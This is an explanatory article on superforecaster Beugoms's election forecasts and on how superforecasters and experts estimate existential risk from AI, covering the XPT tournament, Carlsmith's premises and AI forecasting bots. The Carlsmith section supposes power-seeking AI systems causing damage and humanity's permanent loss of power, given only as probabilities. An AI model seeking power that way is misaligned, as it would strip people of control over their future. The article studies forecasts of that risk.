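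Just before Election Day, Good Judgment's professional superforecasters held a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that their forecast has already failed and try to explain why. It is meant to bring out risks that confident people overlook. Beugoms thinks it a great idea and had written pre-mortems before, but this one did not change his forecasts. He could see only one way for Joe Biden to lose, which was for someone to suppress votes in several battleground states or overturn the results. He thought the election would be a referendum on Trump and especially on his handling of the pandemic. (The same idea underlies Lichtman's Keys.)

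That list was too short. Biden could also have lost if the polls had been wrong by an ordinary amount, and they did overstate his lead that year. By Beugoms's own figure, Trump would have won the Electoral College with 66,000 more votes in the right states, roughly 0.04 percent of all votes cast. Beugoms says the election was not close by any other measure, but the Electoral College decides who becomes president. The close result does not prove that he was overconfident, since strong favorites sometimes win narrowly, but it does suggest that he should have found more reasons for doubt in his pre-mortem.

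He is more critical of his House forecast, even though it came true. Republicans gained seats, and he thinks he should have expected their turnout to be much higher than in the 2018 midterms and to pull the results back toward normal.

Control of the Senate depended on two runoffs in Georgia in January 2021, and Beugoms predicted that the Democrats, Raphael Warnock and Jon Ossoff, would win both. He started from the November results, which made Warnock a slight favorite and Ossoff about even. If the races had been independent, chances of 55 and 50 percent would have made a double win about 28 percent likely. But the same people were voting in both races on the same day, and most would choose the same party in each, so the chance of a double win was probably not far below Ossoff's chance alone.

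Turnout was the main reason for doubt, because Democrats had struggled to get Black voters to the polls for runoffs. Beugoms thought it was a weak assumption that they would stay home again. Democrats had just carried the state with a strong turnout operation, and he expected some Republicans to stay home without Trump on the ballot. Early voting also looked more like a presidential election than a runoff. More than 168,000 people voted in person on the first day, according to Good Morning America, compared with about 128,000 on the first day before the November election. That comparison makes the runoff turnout look somewhat stronger than it was, because the earlier date was a holiday and some polling places were closed.

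Beugoms finally made up his mind because of the dispute over $2,000 relief checks, which he thought gave infrequent voters a concrete reason to choose the Democrats. Trump had demanded checks of that size, while Republican leaders in the Senate resisted. A week before the vote, Fortune (2020) described politicians and strategists in both races as worried that the checks would be decisive. Beugoms says that pundits and prediction markets had mostly dismissed the possibility of Democrats winning both races, so any advantage he had came from how much weight he gave to widely known facts.

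### "The world's best election forecaster"

Grant writes that Beugoms "might be the world's best election forecaster." The published cases are too few to support that. They include only two usable probabilities for outcomes that then happened, 68 percent for Trump's nomination and roughly 50 percent for Brexit. Grant and Good Judgment chose most of the examples, and both had reason to choose striking ones, although they asked him about failures and he answered frankly. The cases also overlap, since the Democrats won the Senate in 2020 only because they won both Georgia runoffs, so those two successes should largely be counted as one.

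Presidential elections happen only once every four years, and Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that the available data are insufficient to show that people who issue probability forecasts of them are good at it. Beugoms is in a better position in principle because he forecasts many kinds of contests in several countries, but he would still need a lot of them to demonstrate skill. If his Brier score were better than a rival's by 0.05 on average, and the gap between them had a standard deviation of 0.3 across elections, it would take about 144 elections for his lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

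The 2020 elections are the closest thing to a fair test of Grant's remark, because the book went to press before the results came in. Beugoms did well, though he reported his results himself, after the elections. Good Judgment (2021) published the superforecasters' combined forecast for the presidency and a selection of their comments, but without names, so his contribution can't be identified. No election forecast under his name from after the Georgia runoffs has been found.

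## Long-range forecasting and the risk from AI

Beugoms has no known forecasts or public statements about AI, and his interview with Good Judgment does not mention the subject. Superforecasters as a group have given widely quoted estimates of the danger from AI. He may have contributed to some of them, although his name has not been found in the results. Its absence doesn't show that he didn't take part, because the public spreadsheet for one of the main exercises identifies people only by labels such as "Non-expert #8," and a participant in another remembered his teammates as mostly anonymous usernames. Superforecasters also take part in a later series of surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's new forecasts of AI timelines. A group's median could be far from any one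 member's view, so it can't be taken as his.

These exercises help with the more general question of how much a record like his should count on a subject like the risk from AI. He earned that record on elections and world events that were mostly months away.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), with which Tetlock is affiliated, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on long-run risks in general. The tournament had 172 questions, some due by 2024 and others not until 2100. FRI could not score the distant ones for decades, so it paid bonuses based on how persuasive participants' written reasons were and how well they predicted one another's forecasts.

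The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The median estimates for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and, for AI, from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
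| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during months of discussion. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because the risk of an embarrassing result was so remote. Some participants gave more mundane explanations in comments on FRI's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details, and another doubted that comment threads were suited to such a complex subject. About half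 the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

The figure of 0.38 percent also looks more precise than it is. When FRI surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. But he acknowledged that researchers had barely studied how people forecast very unlikely events.

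### Where superforecasters part from the worried

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report arguing that AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which is broader than extinction. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment had superforecasters estimate the same probabilities, first separately and then on a shared platform where they could challenge one another. The last round was in May 2023.

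| Premise, assuming the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
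| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that the technology was coming and that it would be hard to make safe, but much less likely that failures would grow into an irreversible disaster. Part of the remaining disagreement is ethical, because the last premise depends on what one values about the future.

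Their estimates of the overall risk varied, however. Multiplying their six medians gives 0.2 percent, less than the 1 percent they gave for the whole argument, though medians from a group need not multiply the way one person's probabilities do. In separate questions, they gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks, would arrive by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together, those two estimates imply at least a 2.4 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. The longer period accounts for some of the difference, but how the question divides up the problem probably matters too.

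### What the near-term questions showed

The forecasts for 2100 will never produce useful scores. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38 percent gets a Brier score of about 0.00003 and one of 3 percent gets 0.0018, both nearly perfect. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Questions in the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, typically resolved within months.

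XPT's shorter questions were meant to help with this. FRI's 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the 38 that had resolved by the middle of that year. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI gives the results on AI progress in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

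| AI result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

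Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters much more so. Something similar happened in an earlier contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

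The superforecasters seem to have expected less technological change than the experts in both AI and climate technology. This hurt their forecasts on AI but helped them on climate technology, where both groups expected more progress than there was. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, closer to the actual $7.50 than the experts' $3.50. They were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

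FRI had hoped to use participants' accuracy on the short-run questions to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. It found almost no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, provides some evidence on forecasting over longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

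Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 on a 0-to-1 version of the score. This was not simply because they raised more alarms. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. As the forecasting horizon lengthened, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

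Tetlock and colleagues think the contrast may arise because the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics that move a border. The risk from AI involves both kinds of problem. Specialists may be better at forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, but have less of an advantage in forecasting how governments and companies will respond. This would fit the XPT results on benchmarks, but it is an extrapolation from a small study. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered in a hurry. The generalists were not superforecasters, so the study can't show how someone with Beugoms's record would have done. Tetlock and colleagues also chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance of predicting them.

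Their questions about nuclear war are closer to the question of extinction from AI, because neither event had a useful base rate. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 11 percent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Over 100 years the two groups' estimates were almost identical, at 40 and 42 percent, so knowing which group had been more accurate would barely change the long-range estimate. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. A low estimate of the chance of a catastrophe looks better every year that the catastrophe does not happen, even if the estimate was too low.

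### How far to trust superforecasters on AI risk

One reason to trust the superforecasters is that their probabilities have proved informative on hundreds of scored questions, while few AI experts have a comparable record. They may also have had fewer prior commitments on the subject. People often go into AI safety because they are already worried about AI, and about 42 percent of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which that concern is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also tended to give lower estimates of risk.

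However, people may also be worried because they have studied the problem. In the year before XPT, 44 percent of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11 percent of the superforecasters. Knowing what other people believe is a different skill from knowing what AI will do. The superforecasters' record comes from short-range questions, and in XPT the results on those questions did not indicate whose long-range view was better. Carlsmith, whose employer paid for Good Judgment's exercise, became somewhat less confident in his own view after seeing the results, but he was unsure how much to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions.

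The main argument against the XPT superforecasters is that they badly underestimated AI progress. If they thought powerful AI was further off than it was, they may have underestimated its dangers for the same reason. They gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while the experts gave 9 percent.

Good Judgment's exercise partly counters this argument, because its superforecasters thought advanced AI was more likely than Carlsmith did but still thought catastrophe was less likely. Faster progress should therefore raise their estimates, but not necessarily to the experts' level. The four AI results are also closely related, so they are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

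Critics can also say that the superforecasters never engaged seriously with the arguments. Some XPT participants complained that there was little real debate. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work through the dispute. FRI reported that the worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Closer engagement evidently does not resolve the disagreement, though FRI had picked the participants because they disagreed.

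The 22 also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. This resembles Beugoms's habit of writing down in advance what would make him revise a forecast, which is probably the part of his method that transfers best. His close reading of polls has no obvious equivalent here. On balance, the superforecasters' low numbers are a reason for someone very worried about AI to be less certain, but they are not strong enough evidence to reject the experts' estimates. Success at forecasting elections adds little credibility to one person's estimate for 2100.

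### AI systems as forecasters

AI now competes with superforecasters on ordinary short-range questions, though the results from 2026 differ on who is ahead. FRI announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on ForecastBench, its forecasting benchmark, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, and in August bots held five of the top ten places in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and writes that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, though its skill on other kinds is not yet established. In Metaculus's summer comparison, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. They had led by 20 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*,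 reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new models with superforecasters' results from 2024, and in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the models and the superforecasters never answered the same questions. De Neufville has the opposite interest, since he works with an AI forecasting company. Metaculus did give its professionals and the bots the same questions, but those professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who have yet to compete directly with the newest systems.
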